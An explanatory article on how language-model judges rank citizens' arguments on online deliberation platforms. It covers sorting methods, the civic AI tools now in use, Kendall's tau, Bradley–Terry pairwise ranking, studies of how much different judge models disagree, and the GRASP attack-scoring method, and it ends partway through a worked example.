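# AI Ranking of Arguments in Public Deliberation and Its Effect on Which Positions Are Seen

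## Why large deliberations need something to choose which arguments people see

A deliberation platform is an online service where people submit, read, discuss and often vote on arguments or proposals about a public question. Governments, city councils and political parties run such platforms to divide up a neighbourhood budget, draft a policy or find out what people think. Two of the best known, Consul and Decidim, are free software that any city can install. Madrid has used Consul since 2015, and Decidim comes from Barcelona.

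Successful platforms attract far more text than anyone will read. Janssens and Van De Putte (2026), in *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation*, looked at 19 projects on four platforms and found an average of 2,724 proposals per project. The median was 628, and the projects ranged from 83 proposals to 18,859. The researchers think even 83 is probably too many for a typical user.

Suppose a platform holds 10,000 arguments and shows ten on a screen. Reading them all at thirty seconds each would take about 83 hours. If 5,000 people visit and each reads one screen, they make 50,000 readings in total, enough for five per argument if the platform spreads them evenly. If every visitor sees the same list in the same order, ten arguments get 5,000 readings each and the other 9,990 get none. The choice of which ten arguments to show therefore determines which positions have a chance to persuade anyone.

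Researchers still have to infer, in part, how strongly the order of arguments affects attention on these platforms. Janssens and Van De Putte know of no systematic experiments on it and rely on research into search engines, where most attention goes to the top results and most people never leave the first page. People are probably no more patient with a list of 10,000 policy arguments.

### Where selection happens

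Selection is most visible in the ordered list, but it also happens at several other points in a consultation. A hospital nurse who works nights, for example, might object to a plan to stop the city's buses at eleven.

While the debate is open, a ranking gives the nurse's comment a position, say 4,120th. A judge model, a language model asked to score, compare or rank texts written by others, can assign this position from the wording alone. Unlike a vote count, it can therefore rank a comment that nobody has opened yet. The platform may also give each visitor a separate slate, the limited set of arguments that a person sees. A model can choose comments that match the visitor's interests or look for ten that differ from one another.

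Once submissions close, the organisers usually begin theme coding, which means assigning each comment to one or more topics so that they can count and report the whole set. A language model can propose the topics, assign the comments, or do both. If it files the nurse's comment under "cost of transport" because no topic exists for shift workers, the comment still counts towards the total, but its point is lost. Next, a person or a model condenses thousands of comments into a few pages, where most appear only as part of a phrase, if at all. Somebody then draws up a shortlist for officials, perhaps five proposals for a council meeting or a dozen quotations for a minister. A model can draft that too, using whatever criterion its instructions contain.

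These steps affect one another. A comment that starts low on the list collects few votes, and if the organisers later use votes to pick statements for their summary, its low starting position also keeps it out of the summary.

### What a list is for and what can go into it

The best order for a list of proposals depends on what people will do with it, and Janssens and Van De Putte distinguish three purposes. Sorting for online deliberation orders the proposals that people are still reading, amending and supporting. Sorting for offline deliberation selects what a committee or assembly will discuss in person. In one neighbourhood of The Hague, the OpenStad platform uses residents' "likes" to determine which items go to the neighbourhood council. Sorting for voting orders the options people vote on.

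The requirements for a shortlist of proposals depend on how it will be used. A meeting has one agenda, so everybody needs the same shortlist, and Janssens and Van De Putte argue that it should reflect the size of the groups behind the proposals. They ask the same of a list for voting, although a platform can shuffle the selected options for each voter to offset the advantage of being first. In an open debate, the list changes as new proposals arrive, two visitors can see different versions, and giving every group some hearing matters more than giving large groups a larger one.

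As for what a sorting method can draw on, they name three kinds of input:

- the content of a proposal, including its title, description, tags, location and cost;
- evaluations by earlier users, usually likes;
- metadata, such as when somebody posted the proposal, who did so, and how many people have viewed it.

Comments can supply all three, since their number is metadata and their text may contain judgements and new ideas. Platforms use content the least. Janssens and Van De Putte found that content other than cost was mostly unexplored as a basis for sorting, and they note that using it may require a human or an AI system to interpret the descriptions. Language models can do this with little human effort, which is largely why they matter here.

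Platforms seldom give a reason for the order they use. Janssens and Van De Putte examined eight and found no common default. Adhocracy+ and Your Priorities sort by date, Decidim and Parta sort randomly, LiquidFeedback sorts proportionally, and Consul combines several inputs. Six of the eight let users change the order, most often to newest first or most approvals first. Only two used a different method for voting than for debate. Go Vocal, a commercial platform, offers an option that combines "approvals, activity, date and engagement", but repeated enquiries to the company did not establish what those terms refer to. LiquidFeedback does give a reason for its order. Its developers used to sort by approvals but replaced that method after running into its shortcomings.

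### Why no order is neutral

Sorting arguments by date gives people a reason to time their posts strategically, even though date looks like the most neutral criterion. If the 10,000 arguments arrive evenly over fifty days and the newest appear first, each spends about 72 minutes on the opening screen. If the oldest appear first, the first ten stay there for the whole fifty days. People can respond by posting the moment the call opens, resubmitting copies every other day, or waiting until just before the deadline. Janssens and Van De Putte point out that this undoes one of the main attractions of an online debate, which is that people can join whenever it suits them.

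Ranking by popularity has a more serious defect, which Janssens and Van De Putte show with an example. A hundred users have inspected thirty proposals. One group of 45 approves the ten proposals of type x, another group of 35 approves the ten of type y, and the remaining 20 users approve the ten of type z. Sorting by approvals puts all ten x proposals first, so a ten-item screen shows nothing that the other 55 users support. The z proposals begin at position 21. A proportional order would start x, y, x, y, z. A maximal-coverage order, which lets as many users as possible find something they approve near the top, would start x, y, z. Janssens and Van De Putte prefer the maximal-coverage order while debate is still open, because at that stage a group's size should not decide whether others hear it.

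According to Janssens and Van De Putte, approvals are evidence of quality, and so justify a proposal's rank, only if voters are about equally competent and judge independently, and the proposals are equally easy to assess. But members of one group tend to approve the same things, and unusual ideas are harder to judge than familiar ones. A proposal near the top also collects more approvals because more people see it, so unless the platform corrects for views, a mediocre early favourite can stay above better proposals that arrive later. The people who approve proposals also do not represent the public, because many citizens lack the skills or the wish to take part online. A minority view on the platform may therefore not be a minority view among the public.

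Random order avoids most of this and is probably the best of the simple methods, but how often an argument is seen still depends a good deal on luck. If each of the 5,000 visitors gets an independent random ten, an argument appears on five screens on average, but about 67 of the 10,000 will appear on none and more than 300 will appear on ten or more. A visitor may also get ten arguments with hardly any support, and approving a good proposal doesn't make others more likely to see it, which Janssens and Van De Putte expect to reduce people's motivation.

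"Random" also means different things on different platforms. Parta reshuffles at every view, while Decidim keeps one order for a browser session. Go Vocal shows everyone the same order and reshuffles it once a day. Over fifty days, Go Vocal's method could put at most 500 of the 10,000 arguments on the opening screen.

A language model that ranks arguments by their content would not depend on when they were posted or on earlier votes. It would need a standard for what makes an argument good, which the organisers could write down or leave to the model. That standard would then determine which arguments people see, as timing and votes do in the other methods.

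### What the tools in use do

The broadest survey of AI in public participation is *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It covers 50 uses of AI in 22 countries. *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, explains that the foundation worked on the study with the OECD and drew on the same cases for a shorter policy brief. The OECD study's chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* divides the uses into nine types: drafting information, sense-making, translation, transcription, virtual assistance, moderation, facilitation, simulation, and the design of whole platforms.

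None of the nine types involves ranking arguments by merit. The most widespread are virtual assistance, translation and sense-making. Sense-making covers the use of software to analyse large bodies of text by grouping comments, tagging them and picking out unusual ones. The organisers of the Grand Débat, France's 2019 national consultation, used a tool called Arlequin AI to analyse and cluster its 1.9 million online submissions. The UK government's Consult tool similarly extracts themes from consultation responses.

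Go Vocal's software, a typical commercial example, can tag submissions automatically using labels the organisers supply, a few hand-tagged examples, or positive and negative sentiment, according to Go Vocal's *AI Analysis*. It also summarises free-text answers. In 2024, the city of Cambridge in England used the company's tool to analyse comments about design rules for its northern neighbourhoods. The OECD reports that the council's consultation team estimated the tool saved about half the time needed for the analysis. That estimate doesn't measure whether the resulting report matched what residents wrote.

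The startup Dembrane works with spoken discussion. At a three-day community dialogue in Derry/Londonderry in April 2025, facilitators used its tool Echo to transcribe conversations, identify topics and opinions, and draft reports.

Sensemaker, from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, comes closer to choosing individual arguments, because its summaries present particular statements as common ground or as points of difference. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, version 1.0.0 samples these statements by their counts of agree, disagree and pass votes, not with a language model. It leaves out any statement with fewer than 20 votes and uses text analysis only to sort statements into categories. The 20-vote minimum prevents two early votes from passing for broad support, but it also keeps statements that few people saw out of those sections of the summary, whatever their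 content. Jigsaw applied these methods to a civic conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and calls them experimental in *sensemaking-tools*, its public code repository. Polis, which many governments have used, also works from participants' votes on one another's statements.

The newest national platform is Hungary's Közhang (roughly, "public voice"), which opened on 31 August 2026 with a consultation on renewing public media, as Népszava's *Radnai Márk* (2026) reported. The plan was for participants to read background material and give their views, software to look for patterns, and independent experts to interpret the results before proposals went to decision-makers. *A Tisza mindenkit meg akar hallgatni* (2026), an opinion piece in 444.hu, described AI as part of the processing and stressed that participants would have no power to decide. A data scientist interviewed before the launch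 for Frank's *Nemzeti konzultáció helyett az AI alakíthatja majd a közös álláspontot* (2026) thought AI would probably be used but said that nobody outside yet knew the mechanism.

The first round closed in November with more than 16,000 participants. According to Magyar Hírlap's *Lezárult a közmédia megújulásáról szóló társadalmi egyeztetés* (2026), the organisers aggregated the answers anonymously and weighted them to match the adult online population, so that graduates and Budapest residents, who were overrepresented, counted for less. AI's role in the processing remains unclear.

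Two projects come closer to having a model order what people read. In a 2021 experiment on Madrid's platform, software chose which proposals to suggest to each participant based on their interests. The OECD reports that this reduced information overload, though the experiment's automatic summaries of comments needed more work. In Massachusetts, where legislators file more than 6,000 bills a year, a non-profit platform called MAPLE uses AI to summarise bills and tag them by topic. It is testing a feature that would rank citizens' written testimonies, intended to foster constructive dialogue and consensus.

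Most civic tools group and summarise, and none of the documented ones uses a language model to rank arguments by merit in live use. Such a tool may still exist, because the OECD found its cases through desk research and warns that the findings do not generalise to all uses of AI in participation, and a city or vendor could add a ranking step without announcing it. Official consultations already use models to code themes and summarise, but research on how models rank arguments mostly concerns something that platforms could easily adopt later.

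### How to measure whether two rankings agree

If a platform let a model produce its list, a different model might produce a different one. Two measures of agreement are commonly used to check this.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. With *n* arguments there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones.

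Top-*k* overlap looks only at the first *k* places and gives the share of arguments that both rankings have there, in any order.

Suppose that three models rank four arguments about closing a street to cars, and that the screen has room for two.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | safety | trade | safety |
| Second | trade | safety | noise |
| Third | noise | access | trade |
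| Fourth | access | noise | access |
| Kendall's tau with Model A | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Top-2 overlap with Model A | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Four arguments make six pairs. Model B reverses two of Model A's pairs (safety and trade, noise and access), so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Model C reverses only trade and noise, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Model C therefore agrees better with Model A by this measure. But a visitor who sees only the top two arguments gets the same two from A and B, while C replaces the argument about trade with the one about noise.

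With long lists, the two measures can give almost opposite results. If a second model moves the arguments in places 11 to 20 above those in places 1 to 10 and leaves the rest of the 10,000 unchanged, only 100 of the 49,995,000 pairs change order. Tau is then 0.999996, but all ten arguments on the screen are different.

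## How a language model turns arguments into a ranking

A platform can have a judge model rank arguments by scoring each one alone, ordering the whole list at once, or comparing them two at a time. These methods require different amounts of computation and produce different kinds of errors.

### Scoring each argument alone

A platform can have the model score each argument separately. Each prompt contains one argument, a criterion and a scale, and the model returns a number. The platform then sorts the arguments by score. Scoring 10,000 arguments takes 10,000 requests, and an argument submitted later takes one more.

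An early test on real deliberations came from Stanford University, whose Online Deliberation Platform lets small groups discuss an agenda over video without a human moderator. Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate what participants said. The prompt gave the topic, everything said earlier on the same agenda item, and the statement to rate. It then asked how far the model agreed, from 1 to 5, with one of four descriptions:

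- the statement includes examples or anecdotes that support the speaker's point;
- it introduces novel ideas, perspectives or solutions;
- it builds on previous statements and the proposal;
- it raises points likely to improve the discussion that follows.

The researchers compared GPT-4 with eight research assistants on a small sample of 30 statements. For each comparison, they treated the average rating of the remaining assistants as the correct answer. GPT-4 usually came closer to that average than a single assistant did on all four criteria. Pairs of assistants did better than GPT-4 on examples and anecdotes, and groups of three did better on all four. The assistants agreed only weakly with one another about novelty and about what would improve the discussion. Rating a 45-minute event with GPT-4 cost less than $4, and its scores changed little over five repetitions. The researchers wanted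 the scores for evaluating the platform's design, not for deciding which statements others would see, but a platform could use the same scores to rank statements.

Sorting works only if the scores differ, and often they hardly do. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rate 232 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference from 1 to 10. Human reviewers had used the whole scale for these papers, but 97% of the model's scores fell between 6 and 8, and 87 papers tied for the highest score. If those were arguments and the screen had room for 20, the platform would need a tie-break to choose among the 87. Using the date, for example, would bring back the timing problem that ranking by content was supposed to avoid. Single scores also repeated poorly, with a correlation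 between runs of 0.417 (1 would mean perfect repetition) over three runs on all 11,513 scored submissions.

Even a model that orders texts sensibly may score them differently from people. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 631 debate speeches, each rated from 1 to 5 by 15 people. The stronger models ordered the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. One of them, Qwen-72B, scored human speeches at about 4, as people had, but scored speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, at about 1.5, almost two points below the average rating from people. A platform that hides everything scored below 3 would therefore hide speeches that people had rated above 3, though the difference matters little if the platform only sorts by score.

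### Ranking the whole list at once

In direct ranking, the judge model receives all the arguments and returns one overall order. A typical prompt gives the motion, labels each argument with an identifier, and tells the model to return a list that contains every identifier exactly once. *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) used prompts like this for debates of 20 or 40 arguments. The list has no ties, but it also has no scores, so it doesn't show how much better the top argument is than the next.

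Direct ranking puts all the arguments in a single request, as long as they fit in the model's context window, so the model can weigh each argument against all the others. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), this gives the model the most context but makes the task much harder. The computing required grows with the number of arguments at roughly the same rate as when the model scores each one separately.

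*Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) describes how early models asked to rank a list left items out, refused the task, or returned text that software could not read as a ranking. Newer models probably do this less, and a program can easily catch a missing identifier. A complete list whose order is nearly arbitrary from twentieth place down is much harder to detect.

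The order of the arguments in the prompt can also affect the result. With two arguments, a platform can try both orders, but ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders.

The arguments may also be too long in total to fit in one request to the model. Ten thousand arguments of 100 words each come to a million words. The platform would then have to rank the arguments in batches and merge the results. Merging them by rank alone could misplace arguments, because the third-ranked argument in a strong batch may be stronger than the first-ranked argument in a weak one.

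### Comparing arguments two at a time

Pairwise comparison means asking which of two arguments is better and combining many such answers into a ranking. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) used a very short prompt to ask whether Argument A or Argument B was logically (or rhetorically, or dialectically) stronger, and allowed only the answers "A", "B" and "Tie".

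A common way to combine the answers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula that predates language models by decades. It gives every argument a strength, which is a positive number, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j)

Suppose three arguments about closing a street to cars, on safety, trade and noise, have strengths of 3, 2 and 1. Safety then beats trade with probability 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. It beats noise with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, and trade beats noise with probability 2/(2 + 1), or about 67%. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 30, 20 and 10 would give the same probabilities.

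In practice, the platform starts with the model's answers, and software estimates the strengths by looking for the values that make those answers most probable. Suppose the model compares each pair 60 times. If safety beats trade 36 times and noise 45 times, and trade beats noise 40 times, the best fit is exactly 3 for safety, 2 for trade and 1 for noise.

One comparison per pair gives much less information. Even if the strengths really are 3, 2 and 1, comparing each pair once will produce the order safety, trade, noise only 30% of the time. Another 20% of the time, the results will form a circle, such as safety beating trade, trade beating noise and noise beating safety.

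The Bradley–Terry model accounts for the strength of each argument's opponents. Counting wins would be simpler, but unfair to arguments that faced stronger opponents. Suppose a fourth argument has been compared only with safety and a fifth only with noise, and each won half its comparisons. Their win rates are equal, but the model gives the fourth a strength of 3 and the fifth a strength of 1, because safety is the stronger opponent.

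The drawback of comparing arguments in pairs is the number of requests. Each pair needs its own request, and ten times as many arguments make about a hundred times as many pairs, so most projects compare only a sample of the pairs. The table shows how many requests each method needs.

| Arguments | Scoring alone | Direct ranking | Every pair | Ten comparisons per argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 1 | 435 | 150 |
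| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 499,500 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1, if the list fits | 49,995,000 | 50,000 |

At a tenth of a cent per request, comparing every pair among 10,000 arguments would cost about $50,000, while scoring each one once would cost $10. An ordinary sorting program could rank them with around 120,000 comparisons, but it relies on the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Judge models' answers often break that rule.

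Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured how often a model's pairwise choices form a circular triple, in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They turned the count into a coefficient that is 1 when there are no circular triples and 0 when there are as many as possible. They also repeated the procedure to see whether the final ranking stayed the same. Their tasks were ranking homeless households for housing help and emergency patients for treatment, and all three models were small. A Llama model produced the fewest circular triples on all four datasets. A Qwen model's rankings changed least between runs on all four, yet it produced the most circular triples on three of them. A platform would therefore have to check both circularity and stability between runs. As Pokharel and colleagues point out, neither check can detect a judge that is biased in the same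 way every time. For example, a program that always picked the longer text would get a perfect score on both.

Pairwise answers can also depend on which argument comes first. *Who can we trust?* (2026) corrects for this before fitting the Bradley–Terry model. The usual remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of queries. Superficial features of the text are a bigger problem. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that adding features the judge model is biased towards flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% for single scores.

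It isn't clear that comparing pairs gives a better order than scoring each item on its own. Huang and Zhou also ranked their 232 papers with Elo, a chess rating system that updates ratings after every comparison. The rank correlation with human reviewers was 0.410, against 0.422 for GPT-4o-mini's single scores. Comparing pairs spread the ratings out more, which helps break ties, but it didn't make the model better at identifying which papers reviewers preferred.

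### What "better" can mean

The word "stronger" in a prompt can refer to several qualities. Ocampo and colleagues distinguish logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, a standard division in argumentation theory. Each of the invented comments below, about a plan to stop the city's buses at eleven, would do well on one of these three.

| Dimension | What it measures | A comment that would do well |
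|---|---|---|
| Logical | Whether the premises are believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion | "The late buses carry six people a night, so the same money would help far more people in the morning." |
| Rhetorical | Whether the argument would persuade its audience, through credibility, emotion, clarity, a fitting style and good arrangement | "I finish on the ward at half past eleven. Without the bus I walk home alone for an hour." |
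| Dialectical | Whether the argument helps to settle the disagreement and answers likely objections in terms the audience accepts | "Supporters of the cut say taxis can fill the gap, but a taxi home costs more than I earn in an hour." |

The nurse's comment about walking home would score lower on a strict logical test, because one person's experience doesn't show how many people need the bus, but higher under the Stanford prompt about examples and anecdotes. In this example, the criterion also affects which side comes first, since the only comment in favour of the cut is the one with the passenger figures.

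People also argue in different ways, so the choice of ranking criterion partly determines whose arguments rise. Frey, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, used a language model to label 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on the social network X. Public speakers mostly wrote in a civil, rational and constructive way and appealed to the common good. Other users replied to one another more and showed more humour, negative emotion and incivility. The researchers did not rank the comments, but ranking them by rationality and civility would probably favour the public speakers, while rewarding emotion or engagement with others would help the other users.

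There is also no agreed human standard to use instead. For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts chose which legal argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with the roughly 90 expected if they had chosen at random. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 datasets of argument quality and found that only 24 provide individual annotators' labels. With the others, a researcher can test whether a model matches the combined verdict but cannot see how much the annotators disagreed.

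### How closely the rankings match people's

Ocampo and colleagues ran the most direct test of pairwise argument ranking. They took 1,271 short arguments on 20 topics from an online debate portal. Crowdworkers had already made 13,952 comparisons between these arguments on each of the three dimensions. Twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then judged the same pairs. The models came from five families and ranged in size from 7 billion to 104 billion parameters.

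The researchers gave each model three prompts: the question alone, the question with three solved examples, and the question with a checklist of sub-criteria. Each model judged every pair three times, and the researchers used the majority answer. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to these answers and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the crowdworkers' answers.

Llama-3.3-70B with solved examples came closest to the crowdworkers' rankings, with correlations of 0.327 to 0.477 depending on the measure. The lowest figure, a Kendall's tau of 0.327, means that the two rankings put about a third of all pairs of arguments in opposite orders, compared with half for unrelated rankings. No dimension was clearly harder than the others.

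On single pairs, the model gave the same answer as the crowdworker 52.9% of the time. Ocampo and colleagues report this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, which they call moderate agreement. Kappa is meant to correct for chance agreement, so random guessing should score about 0. They report 0.286 for random guessing and between 0.41 and 0.44 for always answering "A", so they seem to have calculated kappa differently. Applying the usual formula to their published answer counts gives about 0.19 for the best model, which researchers normally call slight agreement. The best model's raw agreement was five to seven percentage points higher than that of a program that always answers "A".

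That comparison slightly understates how well the model did. Crowdworkers called 14% to 18% of the pairs a tie, while Llama-3.3-70B almost never did, so it was bound to miss most of those. Many weak judgements can also add up to a somewhat better ranking, and the model's ranking was much closer to the human one than the ranking from always answering "A", which had a tau of only 0.08.

The models' answers were much more consistent across repeated runs. Ocampo and colleagues describe them as stable, with different labels in at most 7.75% of cases. That figure comes from the least stable set-up, Mistral-22B with solved examples, and counts only pairs that received all three possible answers in three runs. The same model gave identical answers all three times for just 35% of pairs. Most of the others were far more consistent, and Llama-3.3-70B with solved examples never changed an answer. This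 is surprising because the researchers had chosen a setting that lets answers vary. Part of the explanation may be that the software reused the same random seed.

Repeating the same answers is weak evidence that a model ranks arguments well. Olmo2-7B also repeated every answer, so a platform that tested it only by running it again would have found nothing wrong. But with solved examples, the model chose "B" for 86% to 94% of pairs, and its ranking had a slightly negative correlation with the human one.

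Stable models did not necessarily agree with one another either. Compared with the best set-up, Qwen2.5-72B had a tau of about 0.6, Command-R-104B between 0.41 and 0.45, and Mistral-22B roughly 0. Removing the solved examples from Llama-3.3-70B's own prompt alone lowered tau to 0.72, meaning about one pair of arguments in seven switched order.

The human judgments are also a weak basis for comparison, because only one crowdworker judged each pair and nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. An agreement rate of 53% could be close to the best achievable on this task or well below it. The arguments were only a few sentences long, and some models may have seen the dataset in training, because it has been public since 2020.

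All twelve models are also older and weaker than today's best, so the exact figures may no longer hold. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) had several frontier models judge AI debating systems and found that the models often agreed strongly. Part of this agreement was between models of the same family, which share much of their training data, and the models' consensus did not reliably match the official scores.

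## How far rankings change when the model changes

When two judge models rank the same arguments differently, the choice of model helps determine which arguments a platform shows and people read. This is a model-dependent selection effect. Misra and colleagues measured it most directly, by having six models rank the arguments in 300 debates. They also proposed GRASP, a method that makes different models' rankings agree more.

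### Six models rank 7,000 arguments

Language models wrote all 7,000 arguments, which come from 300 debates on 50 motions, such as abolishing the minimum wage or requiring the police to get a warrant before a search. Fifty of the debates contain 40 arguments each, written independently of one another. The other 250 contain 20 arguments each. In these, supporters and opponents alternate, and the model writing each turn can read the earlier ones. The researchers prompted the models to write two to four plain sentences per argument, without citations or metaphors. They balanced the arguments between the two sides and across six angles, such as economic, legal and moral.

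The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 Chat, Llama 4 Scout and MiMo-V2-Flash. Each ranked the arguments in every debate directly. The mean Kendall's tau between two models' rankings was 0.337 for the separately written arguments and 0.309 for the multi-turn debates. At 0.337, two models put about one pair of arguments in three in a different order (a swap distance of 0.331). In a list of 40 arguments, that is about 259 of the 780 pairs, compared with about 390 for two unrelated rankings.

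The top-3 overlap between models averaged 0.385 for the separate arguments and 0.410 for the multi-turn debates. If that is the share of the top three arguments that two models have in common, unrelated rankings would average 0.075 with 40 arguments and 0.15 with 20. Another common measure divides the number of shared arguments by the number of different arguments in the two top threes, and unrelated rankings would average about 0.05 and 0.09 on it. On either measure, the models agreed much more than unrelated rankings would. Still, two models typically shared only one or two of their top three arguments, so switching models would usually change at least one of the arguments on a platform that showed three.

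Misra and colleagues tried more detailed instructions, but both versions lowered tau. One had the models judge logic, impact and relevance like a debate adjudicator, and the other had them look for fallacies and weigh what was at stake.

The researchers illustrate how rankings differ between models with an argument for requiring warrants instead of allowing stop-and-frisk searches. The argument is that warrants replace the discretion of officers on the street with independent oversight. Llama 4 Scout ranked it 5th of 20, Claude Haiku 4.5 7th, DeepSeek V3.2 17th, MiMo-V2-Flash 19th and GPT-5.2 Chat last. A platform that showed only the top five arguments would have included it only if it used Llama 4 Scout's ranking.

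The project's website gives these same five ranks for a different argument, about breaking up technology monopolies, so one of the two labels is probably wrong. But in another published case with the same range, an argument for adding a binding "None of the Above" option to ballots came 5th with one model and 20th with another. Six random orderings would typically spread an argument over about 14 places, so the models' rankings of this argument were no closer together than chance. The researchers picked these cases because the disagreement was so wide, and most arguments will have moved less.

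### How much people and single models disagree

Two of Misra's models put the same argument first in about 67% of pairs. Whether disagreement on the other third is a lot depends partly on how often two people would disagree, which Misra and colleagues did not measure. In the human tests reported in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The two studies used different arguments and instructions, so this doesn't prove that models agree more than people do. But replacing one human moderator with another could easily change a list as much as replacing one model with another. The main difference is that a platform relying on one model applies the same model's ranking tendencies to every comment, while the tastes of several moderators would partly cancel out.

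A second baseline is how much a model's answers vary when it repeats the same task. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, measured both baselines on a different task, choosing the most important sentences in 120 web documents. They compared 18 models with people who had highlighted the same documents for their own purposes. Their score is the share of sentences that two selections have in common, minus the overlap expected from sentence position and length alone.

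| Who chose the sentences | Agreement beyond position and length |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked twice | 0.272 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o, asked twice | 0.101 |
| Two different models (median pair) | 0.093 |
| Two readers | 0.040 |

In a typical document of 70 sentences, two readers who each chose 14 had about four in common, while the two leading models, also choosing 14 each, had almost nine in common. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the researchers took each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights. When they treated the models the same way as the readers, the gap halved.

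Repeated runs of GPT-4o agreed with each other only slightly more than two different models typically did. If argument ranking works the same way, some of the disagreement that Misra's study found between models would also appear if a platform ran the same model twice. The researchers used a setting that keeps random variation low, so this probably explains only a minor part of the disagreement, but the exact share can't be known without a repeated run.

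How much a ranking changes also depends on which pairs the models disagree about. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that judge models are inconsistent mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, which matter least for recovering the overall ranking. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text labelling, found a similar pattern with 13 models. In the more reliable datasets, their average agreement with a human coder was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones, and the models also disagreed most with one another on texts that divided people.

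So much of the disagreement may be about arguments that are roughly equally good. If so, it gives little reason to doubt that models can tell strong arguments from weak ones. But it still matters to someone whose comment is ranked 12th instead of 8th, because the comment won't appear on a screen with room for ten. A platform could rotate nearly tied arguments, but a direct ranking doesn't show which ones those are.

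### Newer models

All six of Misra's judges date from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with models released since mid-2026. The closest study ranks chatbots instead of arguments. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) asked five models to pick the better answer in each of 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that users had already voted on. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to turn each judge's choices into a ranking of nine chatbots, and compared each ranking with the one from the users' votes.

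| Judge model | Kendall's tau with the users' ranking |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 |

The ranking of chatbots depended heavily on the judge, even though each chatbot's position rests on hundreds of comparisons, which should make it steadier than a ranking of single arguments. Users' votes put Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both put it fourth. The larger Claude models agreed less with the users than the small one did, so paying for a stronger model would not have brought the ranking closer to the users' own. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim cannot tell whether its low score comes from the model or from that setting.

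Newer models also appear to be becoming more alike. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's study, agreement between two models rose from 0.056 for models from 2024 to 0.178 for models from 2026. Misra's figure of one pair in three may therefore overstate how much a list would change today if a platform switched between two leading models. Models' agreement with readers also rose, but it levelled off at about the level of agreement between two readers, while agreement between models kept rising. So the newest models share preferences that readers don't share with them or with one another.

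### Scoring attacks instead of whole lists

GRASP gives the model a much narrower task: read two arguments and score, from 0 to 1, how strongly the first attacks the second. A score of 0 means the first doesn't undermine the second at all, and 1 means it directly contradicts or refutes it. The model scores every pair in both directions, so 40 arguments produce 1,560 scores. Together these scores form an interaction graph, a map of which arguments attack or support others.

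A fixed formula does the rest. Software first works out which arguments defend one another. If c attacks b, and b attacks a, then c defends a, and multiplying the two attack scores gives the strength of that defence. Every argument starts with a strength of 1. The software then repeatedly recalculates each strength as

strength = (1 + β × defence) / (1 + α × attack)

Here "attack" is the sum of the attack scores against the argument, each multiplied by the attacker's current strength, so attacks from weak arguments count for less. "Defence" is the same kind of sum over its defenders. Alpha and beta, which Misra and colleagues set to 1 and 0.6, control how much attacks and defences count. In each round the software moves every strength 90% of the way to its new value, and stops when the values hardly change.

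Suppose that people are debating the plan to stop the city's buses at eleven, and that there are three arguments:

- a: "Night workers would have no way to get home."
- b: "Night workers can take taxis."
- c: "A taxi home costs more than many of them earn in an hour."

The model decides that b attacks a at 0.8 and that c attacks b at 0.5. The defence of a by c is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. All other scores are 0. The strengths settle at these values:

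- c has no attackers or defenders, so its strength is 1.00.
- b has one attacker, so its strength is 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 1.00) = 0.67.
- a has one attacker and one defender, so its strength is (1 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 1.00) / (1 + 0.8 × 0.67) = 1.24 / 1.53 = 0.81.

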